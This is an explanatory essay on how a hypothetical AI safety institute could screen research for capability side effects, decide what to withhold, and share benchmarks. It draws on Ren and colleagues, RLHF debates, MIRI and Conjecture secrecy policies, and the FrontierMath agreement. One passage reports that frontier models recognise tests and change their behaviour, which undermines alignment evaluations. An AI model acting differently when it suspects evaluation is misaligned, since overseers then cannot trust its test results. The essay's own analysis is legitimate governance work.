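Ostrand first has to decide when a project begins. An AI researcher can try out an idea on the afternoon she has it, whereas a biologist usually needs a sample and a suitable laboratory first. One workable rule is to require a statement from the researcher before she uses more than 2,000 processor-hours (about eight hours of the whole cluster) or more than a month of her time. Small experiments then need no paperwork, but a few bad ideas will be well under way before anyone reviews them.

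For the statement, Ostrand can adapt the risk sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for safety papers. The researcher explains how the work improves safety more than it improves general capability. She then has to argue against herself by naming a way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer. Four tick-boxes follow:

- The work advances a task that capability researchers already study.
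- It helps with a general goal, from a long list that includes efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions.
- It concerns a skill that general cognitive ability predicts well in people.
- It improves safety along with other capabilities, or as a consequence of improving them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several sheets as examples, including one for their own Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. They disclosed that the team had modified a popular software library to make the language model GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, and counted this as a contribution to capability research. But they left the box for general goals empty because similar tools already existed and the marginal effect was small.

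Their sheet for Outlier Exposure, a method that teaches models to notice unusual inputs, is even closer to Ostrand's situation. In it they note that such research could improve active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples it trains on next. The frontier developer's engineer used Ostrand's error-detection method in essentially this way. Again they left the box on the sheet empty, because the two fields had overlapped little so far.

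Both judgments may well have been right, but the people who want to do the project also decide which side effects are too small to count. Ostrand can reduce the bias this creates by requiring researchers to tick every box that applies and argue about the size of the effect afterwards. It can also ask someone from another team to write the case against the project.

### The first sort

A project officer with an hour per proposal can do the first sort. At Ostrand she flags a project if any of these is true:

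1. It trains or adjusts models by a new method.
2. It could reduce the data or computing needed to reach a given score.
3. It would make models more useful for ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report or writing code.
4. A listed developer, or a company that sells to one, will receive something from the project before publication.

If she can't tell, she flags it, just as NTI's screen sends agents of unknown risk to the detailed assessment.

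A list of topics that can normally pass screening would help. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, offers one candidate. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rival developers lose little by collaborating. These areas include some risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways of verifying commitments.

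Ostrand should not adopt that list as it stands, because a result that helps every developer equally gives none of them a competitive edge but may still speed up all of them. Bengio and colleagues also describe work on making AI agents reliable as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard", which under Ostrand's rule is a reason to look more closely. Standards for reporting incidents can usually pass, while a method that keeps agents from losing track of long tasks needs a full review.

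Even a good screening process makes many mistakes when harmful projects are rare. Suppose Ostrand's researchers propose 200 projects over four years, and 10 of them would make a harmful contribution. The officer catches 80 percent of those 10, which is 8. She also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 190, which is 19. The board therefore receives 27 projects, only 8 of them harmful, and 2 harmful projects go ahead without review.

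Screening saves a lot of work, even though about 70 percent of flags are false alarms. If a detailed review takes three working days, reviewing the 27 flagged projects takes 81 days, compared with 600 days for all 200 projects. Some researchers will still see the false alarms and conclude that the officer is incompetent. A stricter officer might catch 9 of the 10 harmful projects while wrongly flagging 20 percent of the rest. The board would then have 47 projects to review, so catching one more harmful project would add 19 false alarms and 60 working days.

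In practice nobody knows which 10 projects are harmful, so Ostrand can't calculate these rates from its own records. It could test the officer by mixing in disguised old proposals whose consequences are known. But an experienced officer would recognise the famous ones, and the consequences of obscure ones are seldom known.

### Weighing safety against capability

The board now has to estimate how much each flagged project would improve safety and how much it would add to general capability. The capability score that Ren and colleagues used in 2024 can help it avoid counting the same improvement toward both. They computed it from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and reading, after putting all the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of tests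 that best separated the models. Each model's capability score is its value on this combination, which accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100 percent if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it from 100 to 90 percent. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. In every test below, a higher score means a safer model.

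| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Avoiding bias in hiring, lending and similar decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
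| Not simply repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked general capability. A team can raise a model's TruthfulQA score just by making the model bigger. Some safety scores were negatively correlated with capability, because more capable models were more likely to flatter users and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

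Whether a project appears to improve safety can depend on the measure it uses. Suppose Ostrand's error-detection method were still a proposal, and the team promised to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The team might use the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores much better because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 percent between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. The board should therefore ask Ostrand's team to report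 calibration error.

A low correlation isn't enough to clear a project, because work that improves the benchmark can also produce a useful training trick. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, the study of what happens inside models, because it lacked well-established benchmarks, so the board has no correlation to consult for a transparency project.

A pilot provides more direct evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both their safety goal and standard capability scores. Ostrand's team could add its error detector to an existing model and find that it catches 75 percent of errors instead of 60, while accuracy on general tasks stays the same. This doesn't test the use that the Outlier Exposure sheet anticipated, so it could make the detector look like a pure safety gain. The board should therefore also ask for two small models, one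 trained on ordinary data and the other on examples that the detector chose. If the first needs 5 million examples to reach a given score and the second needs 4.75 million, the detector saves 5 percent of the data.

That is above the 2 percent threshold that Ostrand was considering, if data and training costs fall together. Unfortunately, the pilot is itself capability research. The team could only guess at the saving before, and now it has a measurement and working code that it may have to withhold. The board should therefore keep such pilots small and ask for one only when the result could change its decision. A saving on a small model may also disappear or grow on a large one.

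The 2024 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ren and colleagues themselves recommended reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change. ANLI, a test built from examples that fooled the best models of its day, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent. A newer problem, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that some frontier systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The evaluation group Apollo Research concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A project could therefore appear to improve safety because its model has become better at spotting tests, which is a gain in capability.

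The board also has to treat the counterfactual effect consistently. If Ostrand publishes a method six months before anyone else would, both the warning to users and the saving for developers come six months earlier. Researchers are tempted to say the harm would have happened anyway while taking full credit for the benefit. The board should assume the same delay for the harm and the benefit unless someone can explain why the other group would have used the method differently.

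### Conditions and refusal

NTI allows research that could cause widespread harm only if the researchers work safely and responsibly, have minimised the remaining risk, offer substantial public health benefits in the near term, and show that no safer research could reach the same ends. The last requirement is the most useful for an AI institute because it makes the board discuss alternatives before it discusses refusal. A biologist might learn what she needs by weakening a virus instead of strengthening it. Similarly, Ostrand's team could build an error detector for drug doses only. It would give doctors warnings they urgently need, but would be much less useful for choosing a general model's training data.

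The board can attach other conditions, such as limiting the size of the models, keeping the training code separate from the safety tool, or forbidding contact with listed developers until the board has seen the results. Each condition needs an end date and someone to check it, because otherwise the board will gradually accumulate conditions that nobody remembers.

The institution should refuse a project when its expected contribution to unsafe AI development is above the threshold, no narrower version would answer the research question, and the work isn't necessary for controlling advanced systems. A refusal restricts a researcher's academic freedom, so the institution should give her the reasons in writing. She may then be able to propose a version that passes.

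Ostrand will also have trouble finding people for the board. Ostrand has only 60 researchers, so most board members will share projects or an office corridor with the applicant. The US policy relies on an independent body for this reason, and Ostrand could ask two outsiders to join. A former employee of a developer is probably best able to see how a developer would use a result, but she may still own shares in the company. Ostrand might reasonably accept her if she discloses the holding and doesn't vote on projects that could affect it.

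### When the results change the picture

Reviewers approve a project based on what they expect it to produce, but research sometimes produces something else. NTI asks funders to check that researchers have a plan for pausing work and notifying the funder if an unexpected finding has serious consequences. If there is no plan, the researchers must write one before they start.

Suppose the board approves a study of how a small language model copies patterns from earlier in a text. Nobody expects the study to make models more capable. Four months later the team notices that a quarter of the calculations in some layers contribute nothing. A model redesigned without them runs faster and is just as accurate, so the project has now produced a better way to build models.

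A researcher excited by a result is unlikely to judge well whether it is serious enough to report, so Ostrand should set the triggers for reporting in advance. The team goes back to the board if a general capability score rises by more than two points, if the method reduces training or running costs by more than 2 percent, or if a developer asks for early access. The board then repeats its assessment using the measured figures. The four team members will still know what they found, but the board can stop them from refining the design and testing it on larger models.

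This second look is also the only chance to catch the two harmful projects that passed the first sort, so the triggers must apply to every project, including those the board never saw.

### What a board could have known about RLHF

The best-known dispute over a capability externality concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have people compare a model's answers and train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that the simplest plausible ways to make AI safe involve people judging what a model does, and that it is hard to work on the more difficult problems before building a basic version. Several more ambitious safety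 proposals use the same components.

Christiano also believes the harm was small, because someone else would have developed RLHF and safety researchers are a small part of the field. In his view, avoiding the method would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He estimates, in what he calls a wild guess, that his work brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

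A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives a much higher estimate. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and argues that ChatGPT started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, which had the same effect as investing about $10 billion in AI capabilities. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An increase of 2 to 5 percent seemed plausible to him too. They still disagreed about how long not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16. The critic attributes at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his figures RLHF alone would account for at least four to eight weeks.

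Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI could have built a product like ChatGPT without RLHF. Christiano thinks training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and that people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they had not noticed earlier progress. He and his critic each offer a comparison as evidence, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, though other commenters point out that their data may also have differed. The critic cites Sydney, Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which he thinks behaved too badly to be a viable product. He believes Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but he is relying on another commenter's guess.

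Another commenter argues that the safety work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replies that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points, but causing harm sooner matters too.

A review board in 2017 would have had little reason to stop the project. Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to be practical for training, and an early test on language models that year did not look promising. But a careful board would have noticed that if hardly anyone else was pursuing the method, a successful project would make it available much sooner.

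The better opportunity to screen the work came around 2019 and 2020. By then the team had completed its first project on language models, a follow-up paper had made the method look ready for production, and some of the team had begun applying it to products. A board could have asked the team what it planned to do next, even though it could not have predicted that ChatGPT would reach an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. In June 2022, five months before that launch, Hendrycks and Mazeika publicly warned that training on people's preferences across general tasks can amount to making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

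A reasonable board would probably have approved the project in 2017 and attached conditions at the second look. It could have let the team study how human feedback fails while keeping the method out of product development. This might have set safety research back only modestly. One commenter who defends the research concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed until models were larger than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited. But a board at OpenAI would have had to keep a useful method out of its own employer's products. Ostrand has no products, so the same condition is much easier to impose there.

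Ostrand's threshold of a 2 percent saving in training costs might have missed RLHF, because the method's main commercial effect was to make models easier to use, and therefore easier to sell. To catch that effect, the board would need another measure, such as how often users prefer the new model's answers on ordinary tasks. But people also prefer answers that are honest and admit uncertainty, so a threshold based on preference would flag much of the safety research that Ostrand exists to do.

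## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Suppose the board let Ostrand's error-detection project go ahead, and the method works. Hospitals could use its warnings next month, and frontier developers could use it to save training data. Ostrand can publish everything, publish part of it, wait, show it to a few people or tell nobody. Researchers normally publish everything because publications help them get jobs and grants. Two AI safety organisations decided this was the wrong default for them, and each publicly explained what it would do instead.

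### MIRI's silence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that has worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen in the debate about openness in AI.

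Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained the decision with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, to show how large the rounding error can be. It doesn't speed anything up, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone about it. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's findings would resemble. He thought it might take years to find out, so he wanted to be able to delay publication for a very long time.

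Soares also thought secrecy would make his researchers more productive. Some had been avoiding ideas whose dangerous uses they hadn't yet thought through. Researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues and leave the question of its safety until someone wanted to release it. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably, even after accounting for its drawbacks. He based that expectation on what researchers said about their own thinking, which is some evidence but doesn't measure their output.

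Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He did not blame secrecy, and outsiders can't check whether it contributed because they can't read the work. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time.

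In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa gives a more detailed inside account of the year he spent on a small MIRI team from September 2022. The team could share its own ideas as it saw fit, but it needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the whole purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, nobody could separate his ideas from the team's. Before telling an outsider anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which ideas came from which, so it mostly told outsiders nothing. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because he considered them close to insights about capabilities.

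Kwa thinks the team was too cautious. His teammate Jeremy Gillen found the same requirements basically reasonable and learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. But he too considers the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a company founded in March 2022 to work on alignment, took a more bureaucratic approach. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only infohazards (information whose spread can cause harm) that speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, so embarrassing information doesn't count. Obvious examples are code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Staff must also hide that Conjecture uses, or is merely interested in, a published technique for faster training, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

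The company assigns each project one of three levels:

- **Secret.** Only people on a written list may know about the project. Everything related to it is secret too, except for items that the members have agreed in writing to exempt.
- **Private.** Named groups may know, such as the whole company or the staff of another safety organisation. Nobody may put the information in a paper or on a public forum. Conjecture advises its staff to use this level sparingly, because the boundary of a group is vague.
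- **Public.** Anyone may know, and Conjecture assumes that it can never take the information back.

A coordinator sees every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, held this role, with three colleagues in line to succeed him. Anyone can ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and he must accept unless he can show why the case is too complicated to accept at once. Opening a project up is much harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. Before a private project becomes public, every member must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

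Requiring unanimity makes a release hard to approve. If five members each have a 90 percent chance of approving it and decide independently, all five will approve only 59 percent of the time. Conjecture may have wanted a rule this strict, but it lets one nervous member block the release of a harmless result.

Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job immediately, executives included. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, in which case the next in line decides. Conjecture treats honest mistakes leniently so that people will report them. It prefers staff to share secrets by word of mouth, and warns them that an online document keeps deleted passages in its version history. It also tells them not to brag about secrets to romantic partners, since an exception for trusted partners would require employees to trust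 their colleagues' partners as well as their own.

The outside advisers are the policy's weak point. The original text proposes four well-known alignment researchers as examples and says that Conjecture is still asking people. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a shorter version on the company's website, omits the four names. It still requires consulting outsiders and refers to the "Trusted Sources" listed above, although no list appears above. An institute that copies the clause should recruit its advisers before it adopts the policy.

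Conjecture also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that any two with the same terms could talk freely. Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, reviewed the company's first eight months. The policy bound all staff and many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to one like it, and Leahy and his colleagues knew of only one that had done so privately. Other companies continued to release more capable systems at the same pace. Conjecture kept the policy but decided to publish everything else faster and with less polish, to get more criticism.

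### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture justified its lists with a short calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74 percent. The other columns show the same calculation for Ostrand's five-person project team and for all 60 of its researchers.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it | All 60 keep it |
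|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 55% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 0.2% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's. But colleagues share a boss, a culture and often a social life, so they tend to be careful or careless together. For the same individual probabilities, this makes it more likely that nobody talks. In the extreme case, where 30 people who are each 95 percent likely to keep a secret all behave as one, the secret is safe 95 percent of the time instead of 21 percent. The actual probability is somewhere between the two and probably differs from one institute to the next.

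The table also doesn't specify a period, although Conjecture notes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 99 percent is each person's probability of keeping the secret for one year, the probability that everyone keeps it for three years is 86 percent for five people and 40 percent for 30. Not every leak does damage, however. A researcher who tells her sister about the error detector has broken the rule, but she probably hasn't told anyone who trains language models.

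All three percentages are guesses that Conjecture chose for illustration. They still support its conclusion that sharing a secret with only a few people protects it better than giving everyone a stern warning.

### What a delay is worth

Even if a result never leaks, withholding it only delays other people until they find it themselves. MIRI acknowledged this in 2018 by listing independent discovery among the downsides of waiting. How much Ostrand gains by withholding the error detector therefore depends on how soon someone else would find it.

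Suppose another group is equally likely to find the method in any given month, and would find it after m months on average. If Ostrand withholds it for D months and then publishes, it delays developers by m × (1 − e^(−D/m)) months on average, where e is about 2.718. With D = 12, the formula gives these results:

| Average time to rediscovery | Average delay from withholding for a year |
|---|---|
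| 1 month | 1.0 month |
| 3 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 9.4 months |

Under Ostrand's estimate of six months, withholding a result for a year produces 5.2 months of delay. Withholding it for half a year produces 3.8, so the second six months add only 1.4. This is a good argument for withholding results for a fixed period instead of indefinitely.

The formula can also include leaks. If 30 people know the method and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet for a year, the first leak comes after about four months on average. If every leak reaches a developer, the average time until a developer has the method falls from six months to 2.3. If only five people know it and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping quiet for a year, the average falls only to 5.9 months. An institute that expects rediscovery within months needs to limit the method to a few people,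 but it doesn't need the security of an intelligence agency.

A longer delay isn't always better, because the hospitals normally wait as long as the developers do. Whether Ostrand should withhold a result depends on whether each month of delay prevents more harm than the benefit it holds back, and the time until rediscovery determines how large the total gain or loss is. Even a short period of secrecy also requires meetings and lists, and makes researchers unhappy. If rediscovery takes a month, these burdens will usually outweigh anything the delay could gain.

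Estimating rediscovery time is difficult, and the nearest evidence is anecdotal. Kwa joined MIRI partly in the hope that Soares understood dangers that everyone else in the field was neglecting, but another safety group, ARC, was already thinking about them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the magazine that three months at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world. These examples suggest that several groups often have the same idea and that the field moves fast, but none gives a number of months that Ostrand could put into the formula.

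Company secrecy makes the estimate even harder. Around 2022, according to Transformer, developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish. A developer may therefore have found Ostrand's method last year and kept it secret, and Ostrand would never find out. Withholding the method would then not slow that developer, though it would still slow the others.

Automated AI research, the prospect behind *Pacing the Frontier*, could greatly shorten the time developers take to find such methods. If automation tripled their rate of discovery, six months would become two, and a year of withholding would gain two months instead of 5.2. The effect is likely to be largest for ideas that a machine can test by running many small experiments, such as Ostrand's detector. An odd theoretical insight might stay undiscovered for longer. Each month of delay might also become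 more valuable, because safety researchers could use the same automation to get more done in it.

Ostrand can at least collect its own evidence. Whenever it withholds a result, it can write down how soon it expects someone else to publish it, and why: how many groups are working on the question, whether the ingredients are already public, and how much a test would cost. It can then record whether and when someone does publish it. After five years it might have only a dozen cases, but they would be a better basis for decisions than guessing.

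### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can deprive a research group of useful criticism. Near the end of Kwa's time at MIRI, his team described its work to an outside researcher, who quickly pointed out several problems. The main one was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. Kwa says he would have left the project sooner if he had heard this earlier. The team's members also had little research experience and trouble communicating with Soares, so the episode doesn't prove that secrecy doomed the team. But the rules had discouraged Kwa from having a conversation that changed his mind about a year of work.

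When an institution withholds its results, other people may repeat its mistakes. According to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried in some research areas, or how it turned out. The post calls the secrecy understandable, but a young researcher who wants to work on one of those problems can't find out whether experienced people have already spent two years on it and given up. An institution can reduce this problem at little risk by publishing its failed approaches, since a method that doesn't work is seldom much use to a developer. It should first check that the failure doesn't suggest what to try next.

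Withholding research hurts junior researchers more than senior ones. A doctoral student at Ostrand who spends 18 months on a secret project has nothing to show a hiring committee, while her supervisor already has a reputation. Neel Nanda, commenting on the retrospective by Leahy and colleagues, points out that academics also lose credit when someone else publishes first, which already discourages them from discussing unfinished work. Withholding the student's work makes it more likely that she will lose credit this way. The institute could let her include a confidential thesis chapter, read by two outside examiners who promise not to disclose it. It could also write her detailed references, but neither measure would help her as much as a paper.

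A researcher on a secret project may also be lonely. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialized largely with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about their projects. The company thought that someone who felt isolated was more likely to leak. It considered, but did not promise, giving everyone some work that wasn't secret and adding to each secret group a trusted person who would know the outline of the project and could offer emotional support.

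MIRI expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, since donors couldn't judge work they couldn't see. But in 2020 it received more than $6 million, mostly from one philanthropic funder. Donors would probably be less patient with a new institute without MIRI's history.

The last drawback, which is harder to measure, is that people who control secrets can use them for purposes unrelated to safety. A former OpenAI employee described the company's publication review to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most of their comments on his team's papers were about appearances, not scientific merit, and researchers began to avoid projects they didn't expect to pass review. Transformer also quotes a former researcher who says that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

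A safety institute has fewer commercial reasons to behave like this, but it still has failures it would rather not discuss and a director who wants to be seen as having good judgment. At Conjecture, only the coordinator could see everything, so a colleague who wanted to question the company's overall direction might lack the facts to do it. Ostrand would do better to give full access to at least two people, one of them from outside. It should also publish each year how many results it withheld and for how long, which would reveal almost nothing to a developer.

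### Between publishing and silence

For most results, Ostrand has options between full publication and complete secrecy. It can delay publication, release part of a result, or share it only with named groups. It can also combine these in a staged release, which gives more people more of the work at each step.

Delay is the easiest policy to run. The team finishes the paper, and Ostrand holds it until a fixed date. If another group publishes the same result first, Ostrand releases its version at once, because there is nothing left to protect. The policy needs a default for when the date arrives and nobody has time to consider the paper. Under MIRI's default, the paper would stay internal. At an institute that publishes most of its work, it makes more sense to publish the paper unless the board gives new reasons to extend the delay, because otherwise withheld papers slowly accumulate.

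Partial release depends on whether the dangerous part can be separated from the rest. The Ostrand team that studied how a small model copies patterns can publish what it learned about copying and leave out its discovery that some calculations are redundant. Readers would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The error detector is harder to split because the same signal is useful to both doctors and developers. Hendrycks and Mazeika have already published the developers' use, so leaving it out of the paper would delay an experienced engineer by perhaps an afternoon.

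Ostrand could instead let hospitals use the detector without revealing how it works. It could run the detector on its own machines, and hospitals would send in a model's answers and get back either a warning or no warning. Ostrand would need some computing time and a person to answer the telephone. A determined engineer with access could learn something about the method by sending thousands of test cases, but this arrangement still protects the method much more than publishing a paper with a paragraph missing.

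Sharing a result only with named groups gives the authors some criticism without giving developers the result. MIRI wanted to keep this option open, and mentioned other closed safety groups as possible recipients. But the number of people who know the result grows quickly. If Ostrand's five researchers explain the method to 25 people at two hospitals and a partner institute, 30 people know it. If each has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do drops from 77 to 21 percent. Ostrand should therefore choose a few readers who are likely to disagree with the authors, because readers who share the team's assumptions add to the risk of a leak and contribute little criticism.

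A staged release of the error detector might go like this:

1. In the first month, three outside readers check the work under a written promise of confidentiality. One of them knows how frontier developers train models.
2. From the second month, two hospitals use the detector as a service on Ostrand's machines.
3. In the sixth month, Ostrand publishes the results of the hospital trial, including how often the detector failed, without the code.
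4. In the ninth month, it publishes the full method, unless the board finds a new reason to wait.

If somebody else publishes the method in the fourth month, Ostrand skips to the last step. The schedule gives hospitals most of the benefit early, while developers wait up to nine months. If rediscovery takes six months on average, the formula gives an expected delay of 4.7 months. The third step may shorten that delay, because a report that a detector works will encourage others to build one.

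### How strict to be

People who favour strict secrecy believe that even small leaks matter. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, an informal list of what a trustworthy project to build artificial general intelligence would need, includes "research closure", which means the project must be able to keep its ideas within a trustworthy group so that nothing gets out merely by default. That standard is for projects that would build such systems, which Ostrand does not. But MIRI had a similar worry about Kwa's team, which was not building them either. As Kwa understood it, MIRI's leaders feared that if the team talked to other alignment researchers, a productive way of thinking would spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up its work.

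A hint can be valuable. Suppose a developer has 20 promising ideas for saving training data, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. If it tests them in random order, it finds the right one after 21 weeks on average. If it hears that Ostrand is interested in a certain kind of method, and only four of its ideas are of that kind, the average falls to five weeks. The rumour saves it 16 weeks, even though nobody at Ostrand revealed how anything works. This is why Conjecture forbade its staff to mention even an interest in a published technique. Conjecture also wrote in its policy that it is usually unclear beforehand which leaks will be serious.

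Kwa replies that MIRI lacked the evidence to justify such caution. His team was stuck, so its ideas were unlikely to be dangerous and it badly needed help. He thinks a team is unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once, so it could work in public until its results became impressive and then go private. Supporters of stricter secrecy can fairly answer that the early papers would still be public and would show a developer where the team was heading. A large developer might not need the rumour, since it can test all 20 ideas at once and finish in two weeks, so the hint is worth most to smaller companies.

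The opposite view is that alignment research can't succeed without open exchange. Conjecture's own policy includes the argument that 99 percent of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are valuable only if people share them. Leahy and his colleagues later added that conversations with interpretability researchers had convinced them that much of the field's knowledge was in short, unpublished experiments. Transformer makes the broader case that safety researchers already talk too much to one another. Many of them live, work and socialise in the same few places. A handful of ideas can dominate the field without enough scrutiny, and secrecy would make the group even smaller.

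MIRI's best reply was that early ideas are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to Faraday's notes, and saw little point in pressing it on people before somebody had condensed it. This is a reasonable defence of not writing everything up, but a weaker one of secrecy, because Maxwell had to read Faraday's notes before he could condense them.

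An institute like Ostrand has good reason to publish all but a few of its results. Most of its papers save developers nothing measurable, and withholding them would reduce outside criticism and hurt researchers' careers for no gain. It should therefore publish by default and require a board decision to withhold. The board would withhold a result only if it exceeds the 2 percent threshold from the project review, the harm of an earlier release outweighs the benefit, and the board expects rediscovery to take at least three months. The board would then record its reasons, limit access to people who need to know, and set an end date no more than a year away.

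The redundant calculations would probably meet all three conditions, since they help anyone who builds models and no hospital is waiting for them. The error detector is less clear-cut, but if enough groups are already working on similar methods, Ostrand may as well publish it so that the doctors get its warnings.

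## Sharing data and benchmarks under conditions

An engineer who wants to use a dataset or a benchmark needs the files, or someone to run the test for her, and Ostrand can ask for a promise before it provides either. Nobody can stop her from using an idea she has read in a paper, such as how the error detector works. Suppose the error-detection team has 300 medical questions left over from its hospital trial, each with an answer that two doctors have checked. A university, a government testing body and a frontier developer all want them.

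The best-documented example of how such a promise can go wrong is Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

### The FrontierMath agreement

Epoch AI wanted problems that would still be hard for the best models. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Such problems are expensive to produce. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch published in January 2025, explains that the institute approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise.

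OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, as is usual with commissioned work. It had access to the statements and solutions of 250. Epoch was still finishing the other 50 and would give OpenAI their statements but not their solutions. These 50 were to be the holdout set, meaning test questions or answers that an institution withholds from developers so that it can check their systems independently.

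Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and to publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else, and its permission to disclose who was paying. Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received an answer only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its new model o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 solved 25.2 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent.

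More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and many of them didn't know that OpenAI was involved. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most apparently believed that only Epoch would use them. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later conceded that the contract was only a partial excuse, because it had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that some AI company was the sponsor.

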